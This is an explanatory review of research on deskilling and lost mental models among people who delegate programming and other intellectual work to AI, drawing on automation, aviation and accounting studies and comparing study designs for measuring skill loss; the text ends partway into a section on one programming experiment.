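# Deskilling from delegating intellectual work to AI: what the evidence shows about lost skills and mental models

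## What does it mean to lose a skill or a mental model to AI?

Deskilling is a decline in what people can do without help after a machine takes over work that would have maintained their skills or taught them new ones. Researchers now use the word for people who delegate programming, diagnosis, writing or legal work to AI. These people may produce more while becoming less able to do the work on their own. The term covers different kinds of loss, as a common example from programming shows.

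A programmer at an online shop asks an AI agent to let customers combine a discount code with loyalty points. An agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task itself, for example by editing files and running programs. It finishes in twenty minutes, the automated tests pass, the programmer skims the changes, and the feature goes live. Five weeks later, a few customers abroad pay the wrong total. Someone who had written the code by hand would probably suspect a cause within a minute or two, perhaps that the points are subtracted before the currency conversion. This programmer doesn't know whether to look at the discount rule, the conversion or the step that saves the order.

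The shop is invented, but programmers describe similar cases. *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company mabl, recounts a team's review of one of its first projects on a new agent framework. One teammate worried less about bad code than about changes nobody understood, because if something broke later, the code's nominal owner would have nothing to debug from. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) prompted whole features into existence without reviewing them. The method worked surprisingly well, but Willison still got lost in the resulting projects, though the trouble was deciding what to build next rather than finding a fault. Both are personal accounts without measurements.

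The shop's programmer lacks a mental model, a working understanding of how a system or problem fits together that a person uses to predict, explain and repair it. Someone with a mental model of the checkout can say roughly what a customer with 500 points and a 10% discount code will pay before running anything. The computer scientist Peter Naur held that a program is more than its text. In the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey's summary of Naur, it is also a theory in its developers' minds of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it. Storey uses the term cognitive debt for what builds up when developers lack that theory, and contrasts it with technical debt, the shortcuts in the code itself that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is the gap between the understanding a person or team has of a system and the understanding they need to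 work on it. It can build up even when the code is clean, because an agent can write a readable program that nobody has read.

The idea of deskilling goes back to the political economist Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) recounts how Braverman described managers breaking complex work into simple, repeated operations and keeping the planning for themselves, while workers only carried out the plans. Research on AI applies the word to people instead of jobs, and the division of labour has partly reversed, because the shop's programmer kept the planning and gave up the execution.

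### Which loss, and compared with what

Suppose the shop's programmer has ten years of experience but has not traced a fault by hand for the past year. If the programmer is now slower at tracing faults in any program, the loss is skill atrophy, the decline of an existing skill through lack of practice. The natural test is to compare how the person does the same kind of task without AI now and a year ago. A year also brings new duties and different tasks, so a second group that kept working by hand helps separate those changes from the effect of AI. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, describes this loss as the easiest to see, because earlier assessments showed competence, and in principle the most straightforward to treat, by bringing back the practice.

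When AI does a beginner's work at the stage where a skill would have formed, the beginner may never acquire that skill, which some medical writers call never-skilling. Comparing beginners only with their own past performance can hide this loss. Suppose a trainee scores 20 out of 100 on a debugging test before a course and 45 after taking the course with AI. If similar trainees who took the course without AI went from 20 to 60, the first trainee learned about 15 points less because of the AI. Tsim and colleagues suspect that assessments miss this loss because it shows up only in comparison with people who trained without AI, but they say there is still no direct evidence of it in clinical trainees. They also repeat a useful objection, which is that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to do some operations without it and do not need to. Whether never learning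 a skill counts as a harm depends on whether anyone will still need it.

In the shop, however, the programmer may have lost neither a skill nor a mental model. They may debug as well as ever but have never formed a mental model of this one feature. A general programming test would not detect this, and neither would a comparison with the programmer's past self, because nobody understood the feature before it existed. The right comparison is with people who built the same feature by hand. Both groups should answer questions about that feature after the same delay, since people also forget code they wrote themselves. A stricter study would add a group whose colleague wrote the code, because programmers have always inherited other people's work. Without that group, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from AI and how much from not having done the work oneself.

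Strictly, deskilling means losing a skill or failing to develop one. Writers often use the word for lacking a mental model too, but that is a separate problem. Each problem can make the other worse. Someone who never builds mental models of particular programs gets little practice at building them, and a weak programmer takes longer to build one when a fault makes it necessary. Medical educators also speak of mis-skilling, in which a trainee learns an AI's errors as facts and so has a wrong understanding rather than almost none.

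All of these comparisons depend on unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task without AI. In a withdrawal test, researchers give people AI, remove it, and then compare their unassisted performance with that of people who never had it, or with their own earlier performance.

Studies use different tests, so researchers often convert the results to a common unit called Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). Suppose the group that learned with AI averages 60 on a quiz and the group without it averages 65, with a standard deviation of 10. Then d is (65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the group without AI scored above the AI group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With a standard deviation of 25, the same five-point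 gap gives a d of only 0.2, because it is smaller relative to the ordinary variation between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels describe only the size of the difference, so a small d for a skill used to detect cancer may matter more than a large d for a skill that nobody uses.

### From asking a question to handing over the task

The shop's programmer could have used AI quite differently. An AI assistant answers questions or offers suggestions while the person does the work. A person who delegates very little asks it what an error message means, then fixes the error. With slightly more delegation, the assistant proposes the next few lines of code, and the person accepts or rejects them. A person who delegates more asks for a whole function, reads it and fits it into the program. Beyond that, the person asks for a whole feature, and an agent chooses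 the files, writes the code, runs the tests and repairs what fails. At the far end, the person accepts the result without reading it.

At some point on this scale, help becomes delegation, which means having the AI do a task, or a whole part of it, rather than doing it with the AI's help. Cognitive offloading is broader and means using any outside aid to reduce the mental effort a task demands. Using a shopping list offloads only memory, whereas having someone else choose the food is delegation. People have offloaded thinking since they began to write, mostly without alarm. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that generative AI differs from earlier aids because it also produces explanations, weighs alternatives and recommends actions, and that the danger is "unstructured delegation" rather than deskilling as such. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it suggests asking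 which part of the thinking a person has handed over, as well as how much.

Delegation between people usually moves responsibility along with the work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define it as a sequence of decisions that allocates a task and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The shop's programmer transferred the work and a good deal of authority, but still has to answer the complaint about the wrong total. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also rate tasks by how easily someone can check the outcome, and note that a task with an easy check needs little trust in whoever does it. The programmer's choice was not foolish, because passing tests gave a reason to accept the code without reading it, but reading it might have built a mental model.

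The same point on the scale can mean different things for different people. Tsim and colleagues give the example of listing the possible diagnoses for a patient with chest pain. They would not have a second-year medical student use AI for this task on the first day of an emergency rotation, but they think a senior resident who has seen hundreds of such patients could use it as support without harm to clinical reasoning. They have not yet tested this proposal, but it fits the distinction between people who are forming a skill and people who already have one.

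In software, delegating work to AI is already routine. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly report of GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code. More than 40% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other people can review before they go in, began with an agent's first draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These figures don't measure how much of the draft a person then rewrote or understood.

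For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about their previous month's code. On average, they reported that agents alone wrote about 47% of it, while they wrote 38% themselves with some AI assistance and 27% entirely by hand. (The total exceeds 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Only about 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code. That share was about a quarter among senior developers and smaller among juniors, who leaned towards AI assistance. So the developers with the most skill to lose are, if anything, readier to delegate than those still learning. These self-reports are rough, and JetBrains asked about code rather than skill.

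### A person's ability and the output of person plus AI

Suppose a programmer finishes two features a week alone and six with an AI agent. After a year of using the agent, the programmer can finish only one and a half a week without it. The agent tripled the programmer's output, but the programmer's ability to work without it fell by a quarter. An employer who counts features while the agent is in use would see only the increase in output.

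*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models this mathematically, without data on real workers. A worker chooses an amount of effort *e* to maximize p(*e* + *h*) − γ*e*, where *h* is the combined contribution of skill and AI help, *p* is the payoff from the total, and γ is the penalty for each unit of effort. If *p* has diminishing returns, there is one best total, so each unit added to *h* replaces a unit of effort until none is left. Effort also moves the worker up from one skill level to the next, while skill slips back at a constant rate. More AI help therefore reduces effort, which leaves fewer people at the higher levels.

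AI can raise output at every skill level and still lower the average, because it can reduce the share of workers who are skilled. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Suppose a skilled worker produces 10 units a day alone and 12 with AI, while an unskilled worker produces 4 alone and 7 with AI. Without AI, unskilled workers gain the skill at four times the rate at which skilled workers lose it, so in the long run 80% are skilled and average output is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. With AI, workers make less effort and gain the skill at only a quarter of the rate at which they lose it, so 20% are skilled and the average is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.0.

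The paradox doesn't always occur. If AI lifts the unskilled worker to 9 units rather than 7, the average with AI is 9.6, and the firm produces more even though its workforce has lost most of its skill. High output is therefore weak evidence that people have kept their ability, and it becomes weaker evidence as AI improves. The model also doesn't show whether ability actually falls. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) surveyed the question in July 2026 and judged that people with AI are often more capable, while the field evidence that they become less capable without it consisted of one contested study of doctors, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. Pooled studies of earlier technologies pointed in the opposite direction.

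Unassisted ability matters even if the AI is always there, because the agent sometimes fails, or offers three plausible repairs and somebody has to choose. In late 2026 the agent would often find the fault if the shop's programmer asked it to. Willison also concedes that the lack of a mental model does no harm for a lot of code, such as a program that only fetches some data and prints it, where a guess at how it works is good enough. But the cases the agent can't settle are the hard ones, and they fall to people who have had little practice on the easy ones, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

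## What did earlier automation do to people's skills?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over. Bainbridge attributed operators' problems to designers, who tended to see operators as unreliable and so automated as much as they could. This left operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support.

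Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may now be a beginner at the controls. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than routine operation, but automation has removed the routine work on which the operator would have practised.

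Even an operator with intact skills may not know what the plant is doing when they suddenly have to step in. In plants that people ran by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Watching the computer closely doesn't help much, because people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Operators are also poorly placed to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do.

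Bainbridge's argument leads to two predictions. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills they learned by hand, but their successors won't have those skills. And the more reliable the system, the less practice operators get, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge gave examples but did no experiment, though other researchers have since tested parts of the argument.

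### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results with a combined sample of about 8,700 people. A typical study tested people immediately after training and again after a gap without practice. Across all gaps, performance fell by about 0.95 standard deviations. For gaps of more than a year, they report a fall of 1.4 in their summary but 1.28 in their detailed results, which have only three data points for that span. After a fall of 1.28, the average person would score lower than roughly 90% of people did just after training.

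Losses averaged 1.54 after gaps of eight to fourteen days but only 0.65 after gaps of one to three months, probably because different studies used different tasks. Losses were larger on tasks that called for problem solving and decisions (1.15) than on physical tasks (0.75). That difference matters for intellectual work, but 88% of the data came from laboratories, and some of the tasks were as artificial as memorizing nonsense syllables.

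Newer studies give a better idea of how fast unused skills fade, though only for skills that involve movement, such as resuscitation or surgery. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who did not use a skill lost half of their accuracy gains from training after about six and a half months, and half of their speed gains after about thirteen. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, analysed almost the same number of results and found that accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks but only about 0.05 on real-world ones. Even occasional use slowed the loss of accuracy. Tatel also notes that, in some of the earliest experiments, people needed far fewer attempts to regain a skill than to learn it.

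It is less clear whether difficult skills fade faster than easy ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another pooled analysis, linked greater mental demands to greater loss, but Tatel found that people retained complex movement skills better than simple ones. The complex tasks were also more often real-world tasks, so Tatel could not tell whether people retained them better because they were complex or because they were real-world tasks.

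### Pilots who still fly

Pilots who use an autopilot still fly, so they may lose less skill than if they stopped flying completely. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which works out the route and follows it.

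The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. Their worst handling came with some of the automation still on. After an abandoned landing, pilots who steered by hand with the help of an automatic throttle and a display of steering commands strayed from their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32 without those aids.

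Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune the older radio equipment, but they made errors because they didn't check the chart, lost track of where they were or didn't work out what should happen next. Seven were miles off in locating the point where a pilot must break off a landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

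Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and secretly switched off the system that would have alerted the pilots to them. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong but often failed to act on it. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked on it, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling readings did no better than the rest.

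Casner and colleagues could not show that these pilots had once been better, because they had no earlier test of the same people and no comparison group of pilots who had flown by hand all along. Later studies of doctors doing colonoscopies did compare results before and after AI. The simulator test was also harder than a real flight, because the copilot had been told not to offer advice or point out problems. But the pattern matches an older experiment they describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight got significantly worse.

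One possible reason is that pilots stop following the flight closely when the computer is navigating. Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that habitual inattention lets the skill decay. But some pilots may concentrate less well and would have made those errors anyway, and the study is too small to show which explanation is right.

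Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions from stored rules, and then made it fail. People took longer to reach decisions after the failure, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness, their grasp of what was going on around them. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively taking in information instead of actively working through the task, and found that the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people kept. This is the same problem Bainbridge described, in which operators lack a picture of the plant, and it can happen without any decline in skill. Lost awareness and lost skill both make a person slow to take over, but a few minutes to catch up may fix only the lost awareness.

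### When an office loses its software

Accounting is closer than flying to the work people now give to AI. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, 2023) studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to handle fixed assets, the buildings and equipment a business keeps long-term. When the firm switched to a less automated program, its accountants could no longer do the fixed-asset accounting. One of them said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the change came during a major reorganisation and caused serious problems for clients.

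Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that relying on the software makes both staff and the organisation complacent. People then pay less attention to what the software is doing, to maintaining their own skills and to checking the results, and their skills erode. Workers and managers may not notice while the software is running. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) had earlier described what appears to be the same case as "latent deskilling" that became apparent only when the firm discontinued the system.

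When the firm stopped using the software, it in effect tested what its staff could do without it. But it had no comparison group and no record of how well they had once done the task by hand, so it is hard to say how much the accountants had forgotten and how much some of them had never learned. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard. Both views may well be right. The skill was still needed, though, because the accountants remained accountable for work they no longer understood.

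### Tools that left skills intact

Satellite navigation is the usual everyday example. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that habitual use was associated with worse spatial memory of the kind that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region, and with a steeper decline in that memory over three years. The device may not be the cause, since people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use it. This is a weaker explanation for the steeper decline, although people whose memory was already getting worse might also come to rely on the device more.

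Calculators are the best counterexample. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two pooled analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators improved their operational and problem-solving skills. Their teachers presumably kept teaching arithmetic, whereas drivers who follow spoken directions aren't taught to navigate. The same review cites an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology. This is weaker evidence about skill, because healthier people are probably more likely to take up technology, and because the studies measured general mental decline rather than the ability to do without a particular tool.

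### What carries over to AI

The programmer at the online shop, like Bainbridge's operator, watches a system that usually works and takes over when it doesn't. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's irony applies fully to AI agents, because supervising them wears down the abilities that supervision needs. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts. The aviation findings give it some support. The pilots lost the least skill in handling the controls and the most in keeping track of the flight, diagnosing problems and deciding what to do next. Programming and legal research consist almost entirely of these mental tasks.

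The older systems were narrower and more predictable than AI agents. A flight computer follows the route the pilot entered, and the pilot can check its descent point with a rough calculation. An agent works from a loosely worded request, chooses its own steps and produces text or code that often can't be checked against a single correct version. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, and that it produces material faster than a person can review it. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but the shop's agent failed while passing every test.

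The effect on skills also depends on how much of the work is automated. The accountants lost their skill at one process but kept their other skills, while a general-purpose agent can take over a task's planning, writing and checking together, so people get less incidental practice. Calculators may therefore be a poor guide to AI's effects, since people who used them still did the rest of the thinking. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats the idea that generative AI differs fundamentally from earlier tools as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

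Other differences make AI look less harmful than earlier automation. An autopilot can't explain the flight to a confused pilot, but a programmer can ask an agent how the checkout works. Most people who delegate also keep some of the work. The developers JetBrains surveyed still wrote part of their code by hand, so they probably lose skills more slowly than Arthur and colleagues found for people who don't practice at all.

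Those rates also come from people who already had the skill. All 16 of the 747 pilots said they had a lot of practice flying by hand during their initial training, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about manual control may not hold if airlines cut that training back. A programmer who starts out with an AI agent may never get comparable practice.

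## How is a loss of skill measured?

High output with AI is weak evidence of ability. In an experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 adults put six objects in order from five clues. They worked alone, then spent 20 minutes in which some of them could give up a fraction of a point for a hint from a simulated AI, then worked alone again. Predictions of final scores based on scores in the middle phase were too high for the people who had asked for hints and too low for the rest. The task researchers give people after removing the AI determines which kind of loss they can detect.

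### Taking the AI away

The withdrawal test is the most direct method. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues randomly assigned people to solve 12 fraction problems with or without a GPT-5 chat window. They then removed the window without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group did worse. Because assignment was random, the gap should come from the AI or from something that came with it.

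Losing a tool halfway through an experiment may throw people off even if they are no worse at fractions. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues therefore gave participants without AI a panel of worked solutions they had already seen, then took that away too.

A score can also mix ability with willingness. Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as wrong, and people's pay did not depend on their answers, so someone who didn't bother to try scored the same as someone who couldn't solve the problem. They reported skips separately to study persistence. Measuring only accuracy can also hide a difference in speed. In Wu and colleagues' last phase, the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had hints.

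A quiz on concepts people have just used tests learning more narrowly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers do two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none had used before. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 14-question, 27-point quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions so that syntax errors wouldn't lower scores.

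Shen and Tamkin needed several pilot studies to get their quiz right. In one, people scrolled between questions and worked out answers from code printed elsewhere in the quiz, so Shen and Tamkin split it over several pages. The early pilots also had five tasks, and people with AI finished more of them and so met more of the concepts. The final quiz measures only what people learned about one library. The AI group scored lower on it, but someone could score badly and still be a good programmer.

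### Testing people on their own work

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people lacked a mental model of their own code. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited the code, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. A language model then wrote 12 questions for each student about their own program.

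The problem is that no two students take the same test. Balepur and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the questions were accurate and similar in difficulty for both groups. Two students who answered 12 questions without seeing the code did worse than chance, so the wording didn't give the answers away.

Not all of the questions test understanding. In some, students identify which of two equivalent snippets appears in their program, which is easier if they typed it themselves. In others, they predict what would happen if one detail changed in a snippet they are shown, which comes closer to testing a mental model. The two groups scored almost the same on these prediction questions, but a good programmer could answer many of them from the snippet alone, without knowing the rest of the program. Neither type of question quite matches the test that the shop's programmer faced.

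Researchers can test how well people understand code by asking them to find errors planted in it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. For a third method, which stood in for code inherited from a colleague, participants only read the task description. The experimenter then planted errors in all three methods, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and timed how long participants took to find them. Because each person worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between people largely cancel out. The researchers hid the purpose of the study until the programming was over so that nobody would study their code unusually carefully.

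Memory affects this test as well. People said they found 59% of the errors they caught in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in code written with AI. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have partly measured recall, but argue that people need memory when they return to a program. That seems reasonable for a program from last week but less so for one from last year, because by then its author would have forgotten the details too.

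Extending one's own work without the agent is the most realistic of these tests. Balepur and colleagues gave their students 20 minutes to add another way to win, colour the symbols and build a reset button, and only 16% of the students had expected such a task. The test's weakness is that people start with programs of different quality. Someone whose agent wrote a sound, complete program has less to repair than someone whose own program is half finished, so a good result may come from the code rather than the person's understanding of it.

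### Evidence from real work

Accidental outages can show how well people work without AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a system that suggested replies for 5,179 customer support workers. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during occasional outages, people who had been using the system still outperformed people who never had. This is evidence against deskilling in this job, and the workers had no chance to prepare for the outages. But outages are short, and they are a better test in a call centre, where customers keep calling, than in programming, where someone whose agent is down can put off the hard task until it comes back.

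Government bans can also interrupt people's use of AI. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of programmers on GitHub during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The study found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of their work, and an improvement among the less experienced. It covered only a short period and measured output rather than what the programmers understood. Some of the programmers may also have switched to other tools.

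Hospital records allow comparisons over longer periods because they often include a measure of performance from before the AI arrived. For example, researchers can compare the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors find a growth before and after a clinic adopts AI. This is one of the few designs that can detect skill atrophy in real work, but the patients, the workload and the choice of cases for AI may also have changed. Liu and colleagues classify the 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues as correlational evidence for this reason or a similar one.

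Logs of people's work show how much practice they got. Shen and Tamkin counted errors in screen recordings and found a median of three per person without AI and one with it, so the AI group had fewer errors to work through. This difference in practice may explain a loss of skill, but it doesn't measure one. Logs of ordinary work are harder to interpret, because a correct solution looks the same whether the person or the AI wrote it.

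Self-report and brain recordings are the least direct methods. People can misjudge how AI affects their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, when tasks had taken 19% longer. People may judge their own understanding better, as Oertel and colleagues' participants generally did. Some people also misreport whether they used AI at all. Of the 37 people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment who said they hadn't, about six had sent it messages. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, doesn't rely on self-report, but it measures only brain activity during a task, so a weaker signal while someone writes with ChatGPT doesn't show that they have become a worse writer.

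### People who cheat, drop out or refuse

Experiments need a group without AI, which is increasingly hard to get. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin could tell because the platform logged people copying the instructions and pasting in code. They then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording and checked that the no-AI group complied.

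If people assigned to work by hand secretly use AI, the measured loss of skill is usually too small. Suppose people who work by hand score 80 on a quiz and people who work with AI score 60. If a quarter of the first group does this and learns just as little as the AI group, the first group averages 75, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. Cheating on the quiz could make the loss look larger or smaller, depending on which group cheats more. Balepur and colleagues thought a ban on AI would be too hard to enforce, so they gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot. Their study can therefore compare an agent with a chatbot, but not with no AI.

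Researchers can also introduce bias when they decide whose results to drop. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This cut the AI group from 191 to 185 and the other group from 163 to 120. Someone who couldn't do fractions would fail the practice requirement when working alone, but could meet it by asking the AI for answers. The AI group therefore probably kept more of its weakest members, which would make AI look more harmful than it was.

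Liu and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the experiment, this time excluding people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI instead. They dropped about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap on the final problems remained but fell from a *d* of 0.45 to 0.20. Some of that fall may come from other changes they made, including the extra panel and a different set of problems.

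METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into a harder problem when developers refused to take part. It had run the trial in which developers misjudged their speed, and in August 2025 it began another with 57 experienced programmers. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided listing tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

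METR attributes developers' refusals to work without AI mainly to their higher expectations of it, but METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. In February 2026, it concluded that its data probably understated how much AI sped people up. The trial measured speed, but refusals could be even more damaging in a study of skill. People who won't work without an agent have probably delegated the most, so they may also have lost the most skill, and a test that takes AI away would never include them.

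METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomizing people instead of tasks. It expects randomizing people to make the refusals worse. A study of skill has little choice but to do so, though, because what people learn on one task carries over to the next.

### Minutes later or months later

Most of these experiments test people within about an hour, so they can show that people learned or practised less during the session, but not that a skill atrophied. Shen and Tamkin's participants had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. Liu and colleagues' participants had learned fractions at school, but 15 minutes without practice is too short a time to forget how to multiply them. Those who used AI may have scored lower partly because the other group had just done a dozen problems by hand.

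A delayed test shows whether that difference lasts. Suppose a group without AI scores 80 right after a course and a group with AI scores 65. If they score 50 and 49 a month later, the AI group mostly missed out on knowledge they would have forgotten anyway. If they score 60 and 35, the AI group also forgot more of what they had learned. Researchers need both tests, because the second alone can't distinguish forgetting from never having learned. They also need to record what people did between the tests and who didn't return. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Barcaui (2025) as showing a lasting loss among undergraduates, but say they can't tell whether the effect in their own experiments would last even a few hours.

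A study of atrophy would have to run for months, test people's skills at the start and end, and include a group that kept working without AI. Testing people again after a short refresher would also show how quickly they regain what they lost.

### Groups that people choose for themselves

Several studies also compare ways of using AI to find which does the least harm, but this is their weakest evidence. Participants are randomly assigned to get the AI or not, but those who get it choose how to use it. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users into six patterns of use, with average quiz scores from 24% to 86%. Each pattern had two to seven people, and the highest-scoring one had two. People who asked the AI to explain its code may have learned more because they asked, or they may have been more curious to begin with.

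Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how strong this kind of selection can be. People who had the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. The AI can't have taught people who didn't use it, so the difference probably comes from who chose not to use it, although with only 37 such people some of it may be chance. The groups had scored similarly on the pretest, but it consisted of three easy sums, which can't distinguish levels of skill very precisely.

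Wu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by randomizing the price of a hint. People offered cheap hints asked for about twice as many as people offered expensive ones, so differences between the price groups reflect access to AI rather than personality. Those differences were modest, and the main one was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Once the hints were gone, the 49 people who had asked for them did worse than the 75 who hadn't. But 33 of those 75 could have asked and chose not to, perhaps because they found the puzzles easy.

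Statistical adjustment can bring the same problem back into a randomized study. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who used an agent extended their programs about as well as students who used a chatbot, or slightly better. After adjusting for how complete each student's first program was, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse. But the agent had made those first programs more complete. Suppose strong students score 90% on the first task with the chatbot and weak students score 60%, while everyone scores 90% with the agent. Among students who scored 90%, the chatbot users are then all strong, while the agent users are a mix of strong and weak. The agent users will look worse even if the agent had no effect on anyone's understanding.

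Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for a web programming quiz that students took at the start, which removes part of this bias. This is a reasonable way to look for an explanation, and it is plausible that, as they suggest, better starting code made up for weaker understanding. But the unadjusted result is a better measure of how well people manage in practice once the agent is gone.

| Design | Skill atrophy | Failed skill formation | Missing mental model |
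|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal test, minutes later | No, too little time has passed | Yes, for early learning | Only if the test is about the person's own work |
| Withdrawal test, months later, with an earlier test and a no-AI group | Yes, the strongest design | Yes | Only if the test is about the person's own work |
| Quiz on concepts just used | No | Yes, for those concepts | No |
| Questions from a person's own code | No | Indirectly | Yes, if they ask for predictions rather than recall |
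| Finding planted errors | Only with earlier results on similar code | Only with beginners and unfamiliar code | Yes, mixed with memory |
| Extending one's own work | Only with earlier results on similar tasks | Weakly | Yes, mixed with the quality of the starting code |
| Outages and bans | Yes, if earlier performance is known | Yes, against people who never had AI | Rarely |
| Before-and-after clinical records | Yes, but other changes may explain the result | No, beginners have no earlier record | No |
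| Practice logs | Show lost practice, not lost skill | Show lost practice, not lost skill | No |
| Self-report | Weak | Weak | Somewhat useful |
| Brain recordings | No | No | No |

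## Do people learn less when AI does an unfamiliar task for them?

The Trio experiment by Shen and Tamkin is the most direct test of this question in programming. Its 52 programmers had 35 minutes to work on two tasks and then took a quiz. They first wrote a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions with examples and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, that could see their code and write a complete solution if asked.

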